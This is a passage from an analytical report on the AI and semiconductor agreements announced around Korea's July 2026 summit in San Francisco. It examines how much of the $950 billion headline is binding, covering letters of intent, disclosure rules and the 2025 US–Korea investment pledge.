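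Naver's model would be hard to copy on SK Telecom's scale. A guarantee on the same terms for 2 GW, ten times Naver's 200 MW, would come to about 187 trillion won. SK Telecom would more likely need customers such as Anthropic or Amazon to make long commitments or bring their own processors.

### Electricity, permits and construction time

A 1 GW data center needs about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. If all 5 GW ran at full power all year, they would use about 44 terawatt-hours, or around 8 percent of Korea's current electricity consumption. SK Telecom argues that Korea can supply this reliably from nuclear power and natural gas. But even if Korea has enough power stations, the lines and substations near a site may not be able to carry another gigawatt.

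SK Telecom has started to prepare for this by signing an agreement in November with Hyosung Heavy Industries, a Korean maker of power equipment, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom and Hyosung Heavy Industries partner on GW-scale AI data centres*. The agreement is meant to secure equipment for 345-kilovolt substations, which lower the voltage of electricity from the high-voltage grid for local use. Securing it early makes sense because a finished building full of GPUs earns nothing until it has power. The agreement covers equipment, but SK Telecom would still need permission to connect to the grid.

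Amodei's main request to President Lee in San Francisco was for help getting permits quickly. He said approvals would be the key to building more data centers in Korea. Lee replied, "Speed is one thing I'm known for."

Even a modest data center like the one in Ulsan takes years to build. SK broke ground there in August 2025 and expected to open about 40 MW after 27 months and the full 103 MW after three and a half years. If SK Telecom and Anthropic started building in early 2027 and kept the same pace, their first capacity would open in spring 2029. A larger site doesn't have to take proportionally longer, because builders can work on several halls at once. But 5 GW is almost 50 times the size of Ulsan, and SK Telecom would need land, substations and customers for all of it.

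SK Telecom based its case for 15 GW partly on a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that the United States would be about 15 GW short of data center capacity by 2030. If American developers build faster than that, or AI companies need less computing power than they now expect, Korea would lose some of the demand it hopes to attract. Naver's 200 MW is far less exposed to this risk because it is small and most of it should be running before 2029.

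## AI services, robots and self-driving cars

Most of the other agreements announced around the summit have no published price. The exception is a $300 million research laboratory that Nvidia plans with KAIST. None of these agreements counts toward the $950 billion, and some build on work the partners started long before July.

| Agreement | Type of document | Published amount or target | Latest step by early December 2026 |
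|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung SDS and Anthropic | Strategic partnership agreement | No amount | Higher partner status in September |
| Hyundai and Nvidia: robot platform | None named in July; builds on a 2025 MOU | No amount | No launch date in the July plan |
| Hyundai and Waymo | Partnership signed in October 2024 | "Tens of thousands" of cars | Deliveries started by 1 October |
| Science ministry and AMD | MOU | No amount; research center by the end of 2026 | Test cluster planned for spring 2027 |
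| National Pension Service and six venture capital firms | Six MOUs | No amount | Investment plan still to be written in August |
| Nvidia and KAIST | None named | $300 million | Head of the laboratory chosen in July |

### Selling Claude to Korean companies

Samsung SDS was using Claude before it signed the agreement with Anthropic. It calls its practice of trying products in-house before selling them "Client Zero". About 70,000 employees at 20 Samsung affiliates have access through Samsung SDS to Claude Enterprise, the version for large organizations, but the company did not say how many use it regularly. Samsung SDS said that in the first weeks its own staff exchanged more than one million messages with Claude, and nearly half of the active users used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

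The July agreement mainly covers customers outside the Samsung group. The two companies will market Claude together, invest jointly in new business and support proofs of concept, small trials that let a customer test Claude on a real task before paying for more. Samsung SDS will also train "Applied AI Engineers" to design, install and run Claude-based systems for customers, but it set no target for the number of engineers or customers.

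The engineers may matter more than the marketing, because an insurer that wants Claude to process claims has to connect the model to its databases, decide what it may do without approval, and check the results. Anthropic has few people in Korea to help with this. Its Seoul office had only just opened and was hiring in June, according to Anthropic. Samsung SDS, by contrast, already runs computer systems for large Korean companies.

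Samsung SDS can earn money from both Claude and the work around it. It is an authorized reseller of Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services platform that gives businesses access to AI models. In September it became the first Korean company to reach the Select tier of Anthropic's partner network, according to *Samsung SDS joins Anthropic's Claude Partner Network as Select-tier partner* (Lee, 2026). Anthropic gives this status to partners with certified skills and experience of running Claude in customers' working systems, so it is evidence of some real deployments but gives no information about sales.

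Neither side has an exclusive arrangement. LG CNS, a rival IT services company, signed a contract in June that lets companies across LG Group use Claude Enterprise, according to Jhoo's *LG CNS expands AI transformation biz through adoption of Anthropic’s Claude* (2026). Samsung SDS is also expanding its work with OpenAI, The Korea Herald reported in September in *Samsung SDS to expand partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic to drive AI transformation* (2026).

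The sums are probably tiny compared with those in the chip deals. At a hypothetical price of $50 per person per month, 70,000 users would bring in $42 million a year. Ten times as many users would bring in $420 million, or about 0.2 percent of the $190 billion a year that the headline figure implies.

### Hyundai and Nvidia's robot platform

A startup developing robot software needs a robot to test it on, but building one is expensive, and software written for one robot often fails on another with different motors and sensors. Hyundai and Nvidia want to reduce these problems with a "Robot Reference Platform", a standard set of hardware and software for developing and testing robots. Universities, research institutes and startups would receive research robots built to this standard, according to Hyundai Motor Group (2026).

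Both companies have commercial reasons to help. Researchers who learn on Nvidia's tools may later buy its chips, and Hyundai wants to manufacture other companies' robots. It plans a robot foundry at Saemangeum, on Korea's west coast, for smaller firms that lack manufacturing experience. A startup could develop a robot on the shared platform and then pay Hyundai to build it. But Hyundai did not say in July which robots it would provide, how many, or when.

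Much of Hyundai Motor Group's cooperation with Nvidia dates from October 2025, when Hyundai said it would use 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and that the two companies would invest about $3 billion in physical AI in Korea. The plans included a center for applying physical AI and data centers to support it. Hyundai presented its July plans as building on that GPU supply and a 2025 MOU, so the $3 billion should not be counted as new money from the summit.

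Hyundai is also fitting its vehicles with DRIVE Hyperion, a platform that combines Nvidia's in-car computer with its operating system for automated driving, according to Nvidia. Hyundai's robot maker, Boston Dynamics, is working with Google DeepMind on AI that would let its humanoid robot, Atlas, carry out complex tasks. Hyundai plans a US factory that could make up to 30,000 robots a year by 2028, and it will try Atlas in its own car plants first.

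### What Hyundai builds and what Waymo adds

Hyundai builds cars to suit another company's self-driving technology as an "autonomous vehicle foundry", a term it adapted from the chip industry. The cars must support at least Level 4 automation, in which a vehicle drives itself without human help under defined conditions, such as in a mapped part of a city.

Kim Yong-beom included the plan in the summit briefing, but Hyundai had already launched the foundry business when it announced its partnership with Waymo (2024). The companies divide the work as follows:

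1. Hyundai builds the Ioniq 5, an electric car, at its plant in Georgia. It adds backup systems for steering, braking, power and communications, as well as power-operated doors.
2. At a plant in Arizona, workers fit the car with the sixth generation of the Waymo Driver, the company's sensors, computers and self-driving software.
3. Waymo puts the finished car into its own taxi service, Waymo One.

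The car needs backups that take over automatically because nobody is at the wheel. In an ordinary car, the driver can still turn the wheel by force if the power steering fails. The powered doors let the taxi close a door that a passenger has left open, which could otherwise strand it.

On 8 July, before the summit, Waymo said in *From the road* (2026) that it was beginning to drive the Ioniq 5 autonomously with a specialist on board. José Muñoz, Hyundai's chief executive, told reporters in New York on 1 October that deliveries to Waymo had begun that quarter, according to *호세 무뇨스 현대차 "웨이모에 로보택시 인도 시작"* (최, 2026). This matched the schedule Hyundai had given investors.

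In *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown*, Popa (2026) reports that Muñoz said Hyundai will build "tens of thousands" of these cars for Waymo and that the business is already profitable. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 American cities at the time, so adding even 20,000 would make its fleet six times as large. At $50,000 each, again an invented price, 20,000 cars would bring Hyundai $1 billion, which is about what the headline figure averages every two days.

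The orders keep a Hyundai electric car factory busy while ordinary demand is weak, and they give Waymo a car made in America. The Chinese carmaker Zeekr supplies the bodies for Waymo's other new robotaxi, the Ojai, and ships them to Arizona as stripped shells to limit tariffs. Popa noted that a car from Georgia needs no such arrangement. Because the Hyundai cars are built in Georgia, the Waymo deal creates little manufacturing work in Korea, although Kim announced it as support for a Korean megaproject in physical AI.

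Muñoz hopes to sell robotaxis outside the United States too. Europe will be difficult at first, because the only EU-wide approval is limited to 1,500 fully automated cars of each type a year. National approvals are possible, and Waymo aims to start in Munich in late 2027 under German rules.

Hyundai also competes with Waymo. Its self-driving unit, Motional, opened a driverless taxi service in Las Vegas through Uber on 2 December (Nam, 2026, *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*). The service also uses the Ioniq 5, and Las Vegas is one of the cities where Waymo was preparing to launch in July. Chung Euisun expects Hyundai to catch up with the leaders in self-driving technology in two years. If that happens, Hyundai could earn taxi fares through Motional, but Waymo might become less willing to rely on a rival for its cars.

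### Korean AI chips with AMD processors

The science ministry signed its MOU with AMD at the company's conference in San Francisco (Nam, 2026, *AMD, science ministry team up to set up AI R&D center*). The ministry wants to make Korea less dependent on Nvidia and to find a market for Korean neural processing units (NPUs), chips that do little except AI calculations. Korean designers intend them mostly for inference, which means running a finished model. A chip that is cheaper and uses less power than a GPU may be enough for that.

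In the planned joint systems, AMD would supply general-purpose processors and GPUs, and Korean chip designers would supply NPUs. The hard part is dividing the work among these chips. If data moves too slowly from one company's chip to another's, the delay can cancel out the savings from using a cheaper chip.

Most of this was tentative in July, when AMD said the two sides "plan to explore" several parts of the agreement and gave no amount of money. The plan became more concrete on 20 August, when AMD said it would open its first AI technology center in Asia in Korea by the end of the year. The center would start with resident engineers and project managers and expand by the end of 2027, according to Money Today's *AMD to Establish First AI Technology Center in Asia in South Korea* (2026). AMD would initially rent out GPUs as a service, and would install one Helios system, a rack that combines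 processors and networking, in 2027 if certain conditions were met.

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the same meeting that building an AI data center takes more than filling racks with one foreign company's GPUs, according to 서 (2026) in *배경훈 부총리 "특정 외산 GPU만으로 안돼"…AMD·퓨리오사AI '反앤비디아 진영' 구축(종합)*. Kim Han-joon, chief technology officer of the Korean NPU maker FuriosaAI, argued that customers tied to one supplier lose choice over price and supply. Others at the meeting wanted the partners to choose projects and start them quickly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Partners with AMD to Build AI Computing Ecosystem... Fostering Korean NPUs*.

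In October, after AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, met a vice minister in Seoul, the company expanded its plans for the center and said it would hire hundreds of researchers, according to *AMD to establish AI research center in Korea this year, hire hundreds* (Hyun, 2026).

The first practical test should come in spring 2027. AMD announced on 4 November that it would build a cluster in Seoul with FuriosaAI and MangoBoost, a Korean company whose chips manage data movement, according to 권 (2026), in *AMD "퓨리오사AI·망고부스트와 손잡고 내년 서울에 AI 인프라 구축*. The three companies planned another MOU for the project. They will test whether their chips work together and how well the system handles real AI tasks. Good results would give Korean NPU makers evidence to show customers, which the July agreement could not provide.

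### The pension fund's venture capital agreements

The National Pension Service signed its MOUs on 25 July with Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Khosla Ventures, Lightspeed Venture Partners, New Enterprise Associates and Sequoia Capital. The aim is to find promising Korean companies and investment opportunities abroad, according to *Government Strengthens Investment Cooperation With Silicon Valley VCs* (Jung, 2026).

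Pension funds usually invest in startups through a fund managed by a venture capital firm, which chooses the startups and keeps part of any profit. The Korean pension fund could therefore send savings to Silicon Valley, and the American firms could invest in Korean startups. The pension fund's investment looks more definite, because its next step was to write a detailed plan for investing in overseas venture capital firms, according to WowTale's *Silicon Valley’s Top VCs Gather with President Lee* (2026).

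The six firms manage about $300 billion but did not promise any particular amount to Korea. One percent of their assets, or $3 billion, would equal almost a third of the $9.6 billion in venture investment in Korea in 2025. Some of the firms were already investing in Korea before the MOUs. Andreessen Horowitz has backed more than 20 Korean companies and recently opened an office in Seoul.

### The Nvidia–KAIST laboratory

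Nvidia and KAIST announced their laboratory on 23 July, the day before the summit. It will be based at KAIST's graduate school of AI in Seoul and will develop AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) for Korean industries and the Korean language. Researchers will work with Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models.

NVIDIA (2026) values the collaboration at $300 million, most of it in computing power rather than cash. Nvidia expects to contribute $50 million of computing a year for an initial five years, or $250 million in total. It did not itemize the other $50 million, which may include research funding. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU per hour, $50 million would pay for about 1,900 GPUs running all year. That is a lot for a university laboratory but only about 2 percent of the number planned for Naver's AI factory.

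Nvidia also plans to fund at least 10 KAIST researchers a year, give each an internship, and hire some Korean researchers permanently. This could help Korea train specialists, but could also draw some of the best away from Korean universities and companies. Hyunwoo Kim, who will run the laboratory, had not yet joined KAIST when Nvidia announced it.

Nvidia is still planning two further centers, one with KAIST's mechanical engineering department for physical AI and another with Seoul National University for a wider range of research and training. It gave no budget for either.

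## How much of the money is binding, and how much is investment

At the briefing after the summit, Kim Yong-beom said the $950 billion consisted of contracts, not investment. He was mostly right that it was not investment, but calling it contracts overstates what the companies signed.

### Orders for chips and money for plants

Kim Yong-beom described the deals as "advance orders for memory chips" and told reporters, "This is not an investment," according to The Korea Herald. If Nvidia pays SK hynix $10 billion for memory, Nvidia gets chips and SK hynix gets revenue, whereas putting the same money into a memory plant would give Nvidia part ownership of the plant and a share of the losses if demand fell. The companies have announced nothing that gives the chip buyers a stake in a memory plant.

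Kim summed up the buyers' promise as "If you produce the memory chips, we will purchase them". On that description, the Korean makers have to spend first and would be left with the new plants if orders shrank. In its US share prospectus, SK hynix listed three large building projects with a combined cost of about 56 trillion won, or $39 billion at the presidential office's exchange rate: the first Yongin plant and packaging plants in Cheongju and Indiana. The Yongin figure covers only the building, not the equipment.

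Kim's statement is less exact for the SK–Nvidia partnership, because the $500 billion total also covers machines that SK Telecom would buy for its data centers. That spending is investment, and at a rough guess it comes to $100 billion, about a tenth of the $950 billion. But SK Telecom and its lenders would be the investors, and much of the money would go to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware suggested that the $500 billion probably also includes revenue for the companies that build, cool and wire Nvidia's AI factories. If so, some of it would go to neither SK nor Nvidia.

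Other official statements made the package sound more like investment. At the same briefing, Kim spoke of "concrete investment and cooperation plans" for the three megaprojects, a fair description of the data centers. *“Another bottle of beer?” Jensen Huang’s joke* (Kim, 2026) reports that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote a Facebook post about a "1,375 Trillion Won Pledge". That is the chip total in won, but governments usually use "pledge" for money they expect to receive as investment. The new foreign investment in Korea with a published amount was about a hundredth of that: up to $9 billion from Brookfield and $1 billion from Nvidia, both for Naver's plans.

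### Contracts, pacts and letters

Kim Yong-beom also said that Korean companies "have won long-term supply contracts". But SK Group and Nvidia called their own documents letters of intent, and Samsung and Broadcom signed an MOU. Samsung gave only an estimate of its deal's value, saying in a release carried by StorageNewsletter that the companies "expect the collaboration to be estimated at more than $200 billion".

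News agencies described these documents in very different terms. Yang wrote for Reuters of a pact "envisaged to exceed" $200 billion, while Kim reported for Bloomberg that Samsung had "won a contract". AsiaOne's *South Korea's SK Hynix, Samsung Elec sign $1.2t partnership* (2026) mentions a signing in its headline (the amount is in Singapore dollars) but reports only that the companies "will pursue" supply partnerships. The weaker descriptions are closer to what the companies published.

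The word "contracts" does have some basis. Nvidia and SK hynix already had their June agreement. By 29 July, SK hynix had also concluded talks on long-term agreements with customers including Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Kim in Money Today. If that is correct, Nvidia has both a supply contract and a letter of intent with SK hynix, and only the letter has a published value.

Microsoft's July agreement, which the press described inconsistently, may also have been a letter of intent. Akros' *Catalyst event* (2026), a notice from a company that compiles share indexes, records that SK hynix "agreed to pursue" long-term supply of server memory to Microsoft, wording that fits such a letter. Any binding agreement probably came out of the separate talks that SK hynix reported the following week.

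The joint release that Nvidia published with SK hynix includes a warning from SK hynix that nobody should rely on the text for "any contract, commitment, or investment decision". This is limited evidence that the deals are non-binding, because the warning applies to the press release and not to the letters themselves. Companies with shares in the United States routinely add such wording to protect themselves against investor lawsuits, and SK hynix had started trading on Nasdaq two weeks earlier, after raising $26.5 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

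### What letters of intent and MOUs usually bind

Korean and American courts decide whether a document is binding by looking at its wording and what the parties meant, not its title. They can enforce a "letter of intent" that contains all the main terms of a deal. In most letters, the parties avoid this by listing which clauses are binding and stating that the rest are not.

The binding clauses usually concern the negotiations. Each side promises to keep the other's information confidential. One or both may promise exclusivity, which means not negotiating the same deal with anyone else for a set period. The letter may also settle who pays for lawyers and engineers, which country's law applies and when the letter expires. The parties normally leave volume, price, delivery dates and penalties to the final contract.

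Suppose a buyer signs a letter of intent to buy a million HBM stacks in 2029, then buys only 600,000. The supplier normally has no claim for the other 400,000. It could sue if the buyer showed the supplier's confidential designs to a competitor. If the supplier had already bought equipment because of the letter, and the buyer had negotiated in bad faith, a court might award compensation, usually for the wasted spending but not for the profit the supplier had expected.

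None of the companies has published its letter or MOU, so outsiders can't tell which of these clauses the documents contain. But full exclusivity is unlikely, since Nvidia has other HBM suppliers and SK hynix has other customers.

A signed long-term agreement is stronger because it can include deposits and minimum volumes, but the amount can still change. When Samsung disclosed its contract with Tesla in *Single Sale and Supply Contract* (2025), it noted that the value and period could vary and told investors to allow for changes or termination.

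### When a company has to disclose a supply contract

Korean law requires listed companies to disclose major business matters without delay. Korea Exchange's *Timely Disclosure* sets the deadline at the same day or the next, depending on the matter. On the exchange's main market, a supply contract counts as major if it is worth at least 5 percent of the company's latest annual revenue, or 2.5 percent for large companies.

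Companies do file contracts not far above that level. Samsung Electro-Mechanics' *Conclusion of Single Sales Contract or Supply Contract* (2026) disclosed in June a one-year order for ceramic capacitors worth 454 billion won, or 4 percent of the company's sales.

Both big July deals would be far above the threshold if they were contracts. SK hynix's threshold, 2.5 percent of its 2025 revenue, is 2.4 trillion won, and its $500 billion deal is about 300 times that. Samsung's threshold, based on its 2024 revenue, is 7.5 trillion won. Its revenue has grown since, but the Broadcom figure of 290 trillion won would still be more than 30 times the threshold.

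News reports on the two deals cite company releases and Kim Yong-beom's briefing, and none mentions a supply contract filing. A Korean company can withhold the details of a contract but still has to report that it exists, so confidentiality would not explain the lack of a filing. Hanwha Aerospace filed a supply contract in July 2026 and withheld all the terms at the customer's request, according to Akros. Samsung signed its Tesla contract on a Saturday and first disclosed it the following Monday, without naming Tesla. The most likely explanation is that Samsung and SK hynix had no new contract to report.

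This system doesn't suit long-term memory agreements well. If a contract fixes the volume but not the price, it has no single value to compare with the threshold. SK hynix could also treat each year's purchase order as a separate sale. The absence of a filing is therefore good evidence about the July documents but weaker evidence about SK hynix's agreements with 14 customers.

Korean regulators have also tried to stop companies from announcing contracts that come to nothing. After a series of exaggerated supply contracts on KOSDAQ, the exchange's market for smaller companies, they required companies to report the progress of disclosed contracts in their semiannual and annual reports. A company must explain in detail why a contract has made no progress, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KOSDAQ 'Supply Contract Inflation' Serious... FSC Strengthens Disclosure Obligations*. But a company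 that has only signed an MOU has no contract to report on, so the plan can lapse without an explanation in those reports.

American rules would require less disclosure. A US company has four business days to report a "material definitive agreement" on Form 8-K, but a nonbinding letter does not count. Most contracts made in the ordinary course of business do not count either, and these normally include a chip designer's purchases of memory. As a foreign company listed on Nasdaq, SK hynix mainly has to give American investors English versions of what it makes public in Korea.

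Nvidia's quarterly reports are more useful because they include the total it has committed to pay suppliers. In November, SemiAnalysis estimated that this total had risen by almost $250 billion in one quarter, which suggests that some of the summer's memory plans, though not necessarily SK's, had become obligations by then.

### Reasons to take the figure seriously

Buyers who need memory have a reason to keep even non-binding commitments. In April, SK hynix told analysts that it could not accept all the requests it was getting for medium- and long-term supply, The Asia Business Daily reported. A customer that dropped out would lose its place to another buyer. TrendForce expected buyers without long-term agreements to face higher prices and longer waits.

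This also helps explain why customers have accepted terms that favor sellers. *메모리 장기공급계약(LTA)에 해답이 있다* (Kim, 2026), a May note from IBK Securities, reported that the agreements seemed to include price floors and advance payments. Kim concluded that buyers had come to care more about secure supply than price, but acknowledged that outsiders would find it hard to learn the actual terms.

Both Korean companies are turning talks into contracts. According to Edaily, Samsung had finalized agreements with its five largest data center customers by the end of July and was close to agreement with five AI companies. Both companies had signed more by October. Neither has said which of these agreements are part of the $950 billion, but they show that large customers are willing to sign multi-year contracts.

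These buyers are also existing customers. SK hynix's American sales units brought in 69 percent of its revenue in 2025, so the July plans mostly extend a trade that is already large. Nvidia would find it hard to replace SK hynix because the two companies design memory together years in advance. Chey Tae-won told the summit that SK had not come to make a reckless announcement and that the plan was "actually quite realistic", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Report a Surge in Chip Requests*.

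All of these reasons are stronger for 2027 than for 2030. A buyer will honor a letter for as long as it fears a shortage, but new plants will open during the same five years, and each will make it easier for the buyer to walk away.

### Reasons for doubt

Three days after the summit, The Asia Business Daily reported that it was still unclear whether the deals guaranteed minimum quantities and prices. Some people in the market called them "merely conceptual". Others thought they only confirmed purchases customers had already planned. Yongseok Kim, a semiconductor professor at Gachon University, called the announcement "more of a recap of already known cooperation plans".

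Each of these two criticisms partly weakens the other. Much of the $950 billion may never be spent if the deals are only concepts. The money is more likely to arrive if they restate existing plans, but then the summit did less to produce it. SK's deals seem closer to restating existing plans, because the June agreement with Nvidia and several of the long-term agreements were already signed or under negotiation. The Broadcom deal is closer to a concept, because Samsung has announced no contract under it and the foundry half of the deal depends on processors that Broadcom has not yet ordered.

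SK hynix told investors in its prospectus, 18 days before the summit, that it usually agrees quantities and prices with customers at the time of purchase, and that key customers may reduce, delay or cancel orders "at any time". Prospectuses have to list what might go wrong, and SK hynix has since signed stricter agreements, but these were its usual terms until very recently.

According to the prospectus, SK hynix's largest customer accounted for 14.8 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or about $5.1 billion. Nvidia can't have bought more than that directly, whether or not it was that customer. At that rate, its direct purchases would total at most about $20 billion a year, a quarter of the $80 billion a year that the SK–Nvidia partnership seems to imply for memory.

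SK hynix's revenue has doubled since then. If the largest customer's share stayed the same, that customer was spending about $47 billion a year by the third quarter. Nvidia's purchases would still have to rise another 70 percent and stay there for five years, or rise much further later.

Memory chip makers' results can change sharply within five years. Memory prices began to fall in the third quarter of 2022, and SK hynix went from a strong market early that year to a net loss of 9.1 trillion won in 2023. In 2025 it made a profit of 42.9 trillion won. A five-year estimate made in 2021 would have had to anticipate both the loss and the recovery. Edaily pointed out that frequent long-term contracts have been a sign of a bubble in other industries.

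Lower prices could shrink the total without anyone breaking a promise, and customers may also need less memory than they expect. SK hynix warned in its prospectus that some customers may be ordering early because they fear a shortage, and could cancel once they have stocked up. It also mentioned TurboQuant, a Google method from March 2026 that compresses the data AI models hold in memory. The IBK analyst thought investors had already stopped worrying about TurboQuant and expected it to help the memory market. That is possible, since cheaper AI often attracts more use, but it may not hold for the whole period.

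Yongseok Kim expected the real test to come around 2028, when investors will see whether AI companies can earn back what they have spent. That is less than halfway through the five years. TrendForce described the headline $950 billion as a framework that gives suppliers a better view of future demand, not as immediate investment or guaranteed revenue.

### How investors reacted

Memory shares were already volatile before the summit. SK hynix's new American shares rose 12.8 percent on their first day, 10 July. By 16 July Korean memory shares had fallen sharply, as investors worried about higher interest rates and a price peak. They were recovering by 22 July, before Chey's meeting with Jensen Huang. This sequence comes from headlines that the Chinese outlet Yicai listed beside Zheng (2026), *英伟达与韩国SK集团达成5000亿美元合作*.

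Some analysts thought the July fall was a mistake. In *세상이 끝났는가* (14 July 2026), Han Dong-hee of SK Securities argued that slower price increases no longer meant that prices were about to collapse, because the shortage would last into 2027. Han still seemed to expect customers to reopen terms, predicting that prices would differ more between suppliers depending on how much each had sold under long-term agreements and how those agreements handled deposits and renegotiation.

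Korean markets had closed for the weekend when Kim Yong-beom announced the $950 billion. On Monday, 27 July, The Asia Business Daily described investors as cautious and waiting for that week's earnings reports. Share prices may already have reflected some of the good news, since investors knew that Chey was about to meet Huang. Analysts also had little to add to their profit forecasts, because the plan was nonbinding and included no prices.

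Chip shares fell much further in October and November, when the PHLX index of US-listed chip companies lost a quarter of its value (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). Samsung and SK hynix had reported excellent results at the end of October and said their memory was selling out years ahead. The drop therefore reflects investors' doubts about later years more than the state of existing orders.

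The fall could still affect the orders by making investors less willing to finance Anthropic's and OpenAI's chips. If that happens, Samsung can't use an MOU to make Broadcom buy the memory for those chips. The SK deals are less exposed because Nvidia and Microsoft can pay from their own profits.

### Two letters from 2025

OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK on 1 October 2025 for Stargate, its $500 billion data center project. At an event resembling the San Francisco summit, President Lee met Sam Altman and the heads of both Korean groups, and Kim Yong-beom gave reporters the numbers. Kim said OpenAI wanted to order 900,000 wafers in 2029, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025). The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips for OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project* gave the figure as 900,000 a month, based on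 OpenAI's forecasts.

If Reuters meant the whole of 2029, the second version is 12 times as large. The monthly figure is more likely because OpenAI used it, but it was a forecast of what Stargate might need, not an order. No contract fixes the quantity, so people can describe it loosely, as these two reports do.

Almost ten months later, the letters had produced less than the announcement suggested. Chey said at the summit that OpenAI was urging SK to supply it with chips directly, which suggests that the letter had not secured its supply. Neither Samsung nor SK hynix has named OpenAI as a customer with a long-term agreement, though OpenAI could be among the customers they have not identified. OpenAI and its Korean partners had planned two data centers with an initial capacity of only 20 megawatts. SK was still developing the one in the southwest in July 2026.

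Nvidia's September 2025 letter of intent with OpenAI has a clearer outcome. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 GW of Nvidia's systems, but the companies never completed that deal. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that Nvidia would instead invest $30 billion, less than a third of the letter's maximum, alongside other investors in an ordinary funding round.

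Applying the same fraction to the July figure would be wrong, because Nvidia could choose whether to own shares in OpenAI, but it can't build accelerators without memory. The OpenAI case does show that Nvidia will let a letter of intent lapse when its plans change, and that a business relationship can continue at a much smaller size than first announced.

The Naver deal's July terms included a share price, a payment date and a financing condition, and within four months Brookfield had signed a contract and Nvidia had paid. SK, Samsung and their customers published no comparable details for the chip deals.

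### Sorting the announced sums

The sums published around the summit total about $960 billion: $950 billion for chips, $10 billion for Naver and $300 million for the KAIST laboratory. By early December 2026, signed contracts with a published amount covered only the $10 billion for Naver, about 1 percent of the total.

The actual binding share must be higher, because SK hynix and Samsung have signed long-term agreements without publishing their value. At third-quarter prices, SK hynix's agreements for 2027 and 2028 would bring in roughly $315 billion. Counting all of that would raise the share under contract to about a third. This estimate treats every customer's agreement as part of the summit deals, but it leaves out Samsung's agreements and any that SK hynix has signed for later years.

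In the table, "letter" means a letter of intent or an MOU, and "statement" means the companies or officials announced a plan without naming a signed document.

| Agreement | Published sum | Type of money | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Group and Nvidia | More than $500 billion | Purchases in both directions, including equipment for data center construction | Letter; an earlier supply contract covers part of the memory |
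| SK hynix and other buyers, including Microsoft | About $250 billion | Purchases | Statement; some buyers probably have contracts of unpublished value |
| Samsung Electronics and Broadcom | More than $200 billion | Purchases | Letter |
| Naver and Brookfield | Up to $9 billion | Construction, including GPUs | Signed contract since October |
| Naver and Nvidia | $1 billion | Equity | Signed contract, paid in November |
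| Nvidia and KAIST | $300 million | Research support, mostly computing power | Statement |
| SK Telecom and Anthropic | None | Construction | Letter |
| SK Telecom and Amazon Web Services, sites beyond Ulsan | None | Construction | Statement |
| Hyundai and Waymo | None | Purchases of cars | Signed partnership from 2024 |
| Samsung SDS and Anthropic | None | Unpriced cooperation | Signed partnership agreement |
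| Hyundai and Nvidia, robot platform | None | Unpriced cooperation | Statement |
| Science ministry and AMD | None | Unpriced cooperation | Letter |
| National Pension Service and six venture capital firms | None | Possible equity investment | Letters |

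## Earlier pledges: Korea's $350 billion for the United States and its investment plans at home

A year before the San Francisco summit, Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. The two governments announced an outline on 30 July 2025, agreed on the details when Lee Jae Myung and Donald Trump met in Gyeongju, Korea, on 29 October, and signed an MOU on 14 November. Korea announced the three megaprojects at home in June 2026. The July deals are separate from both, although they involve some of the same companies and officials.

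### What Korea promised and what it got

The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) splits the $350 billion into $200 billion of "strategic investments", which Korea pays in cash, and $150 billion for shipbuilding. In return, the United States cut its tariff on Korean cars and car parts from 25 to 15 percent. It set the general tariff on Korean goods at 15 percent, or the normal duty where that is higher, and said it intended to cap any tariff on Korean medicines at 15 percent. Steel got no relief, which Kim Yong-beom called "a very disappointing aspect" in The Asia Business Daily's *Expectations, Disappointment, and a Dramatic Breakthrough in a Tense '3 Hours'*.

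American negotiators first demanded the whole $350 billion in cash up front. Korea argued that raising so many dollars at once would cause the won to collapse, and the two sides settled on a limit of $20 billion in any calendar year. Korea can raise an estimated $15 billion to $20 billion of foreign currency a year without disturbing the market, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom*, so the limit is at the top of that range. Korea pays only as projects need the money. It can ask for smaller or later payments if the won becomes unstable, but the United States has promised only to consider such a request in good faith.

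At $20 billion a year, Korea will take at least ten years to pay the cash part. Trump has to choose the projects by January 2029, when his term ends, but Korea could still be paying for them in the mid-2030s.

The shipbuilding money is different because it can include direct investment by Korean companies, loans, guarantees and ship financing. Much of it may therefore never be cash spent in the United States. Industry minister Kim Jung-kwan said all profits from it would go to Korean companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Memorandum of Understanding on US-Korea Strategic Investment* (2025). In May 2026 the two governments signed another MOU to set up a shipbuilding partnership, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *The United States and Korea Sign MOU to Advance Bilateral Shipbuilding Cooperation* (2026).

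### Who chooses the projects and who gets the profit

The US president chooses each project in the $200 billion part. An investment committee under the US commerce secretary recommends projects after consulting a second committee under Korea's industry minister. The American committee may recommend only "commercially reasonable" projects, meaning ones it believes in good faith will earn back the investment. This rule gives Korea some protection, but the American committee decides which projects meet it, even though Korea is paying.

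Korea may refuse a project, but it then gives up its share of the cash from its other investments until the United States has received what it would have earned, and it risks higher tariffs, as *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026) explains. The paper is from the Korea Economic Institute of America (KEI), a Washington institute that works for a Korean state research body. KEI noted that the MOU is not legally binding and that the threat of tariffs enforces it. It also saw a moral hazard, since the United States could favor risky projects with high returns because Korea would bear most of the loss if they failed.

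News reports usually describe the profit split as 50:50 until Korea has recovered its money with interest, and 90:10 in favor of the United States after that. The formula that KEI quotes seems to work year by year. Both countries receive equal amounts until each has received that year's interest plus a share of the principal, which is spread over the project's life or 20 years, whichever is shorter. The United States gets 90 percent of anything above that.

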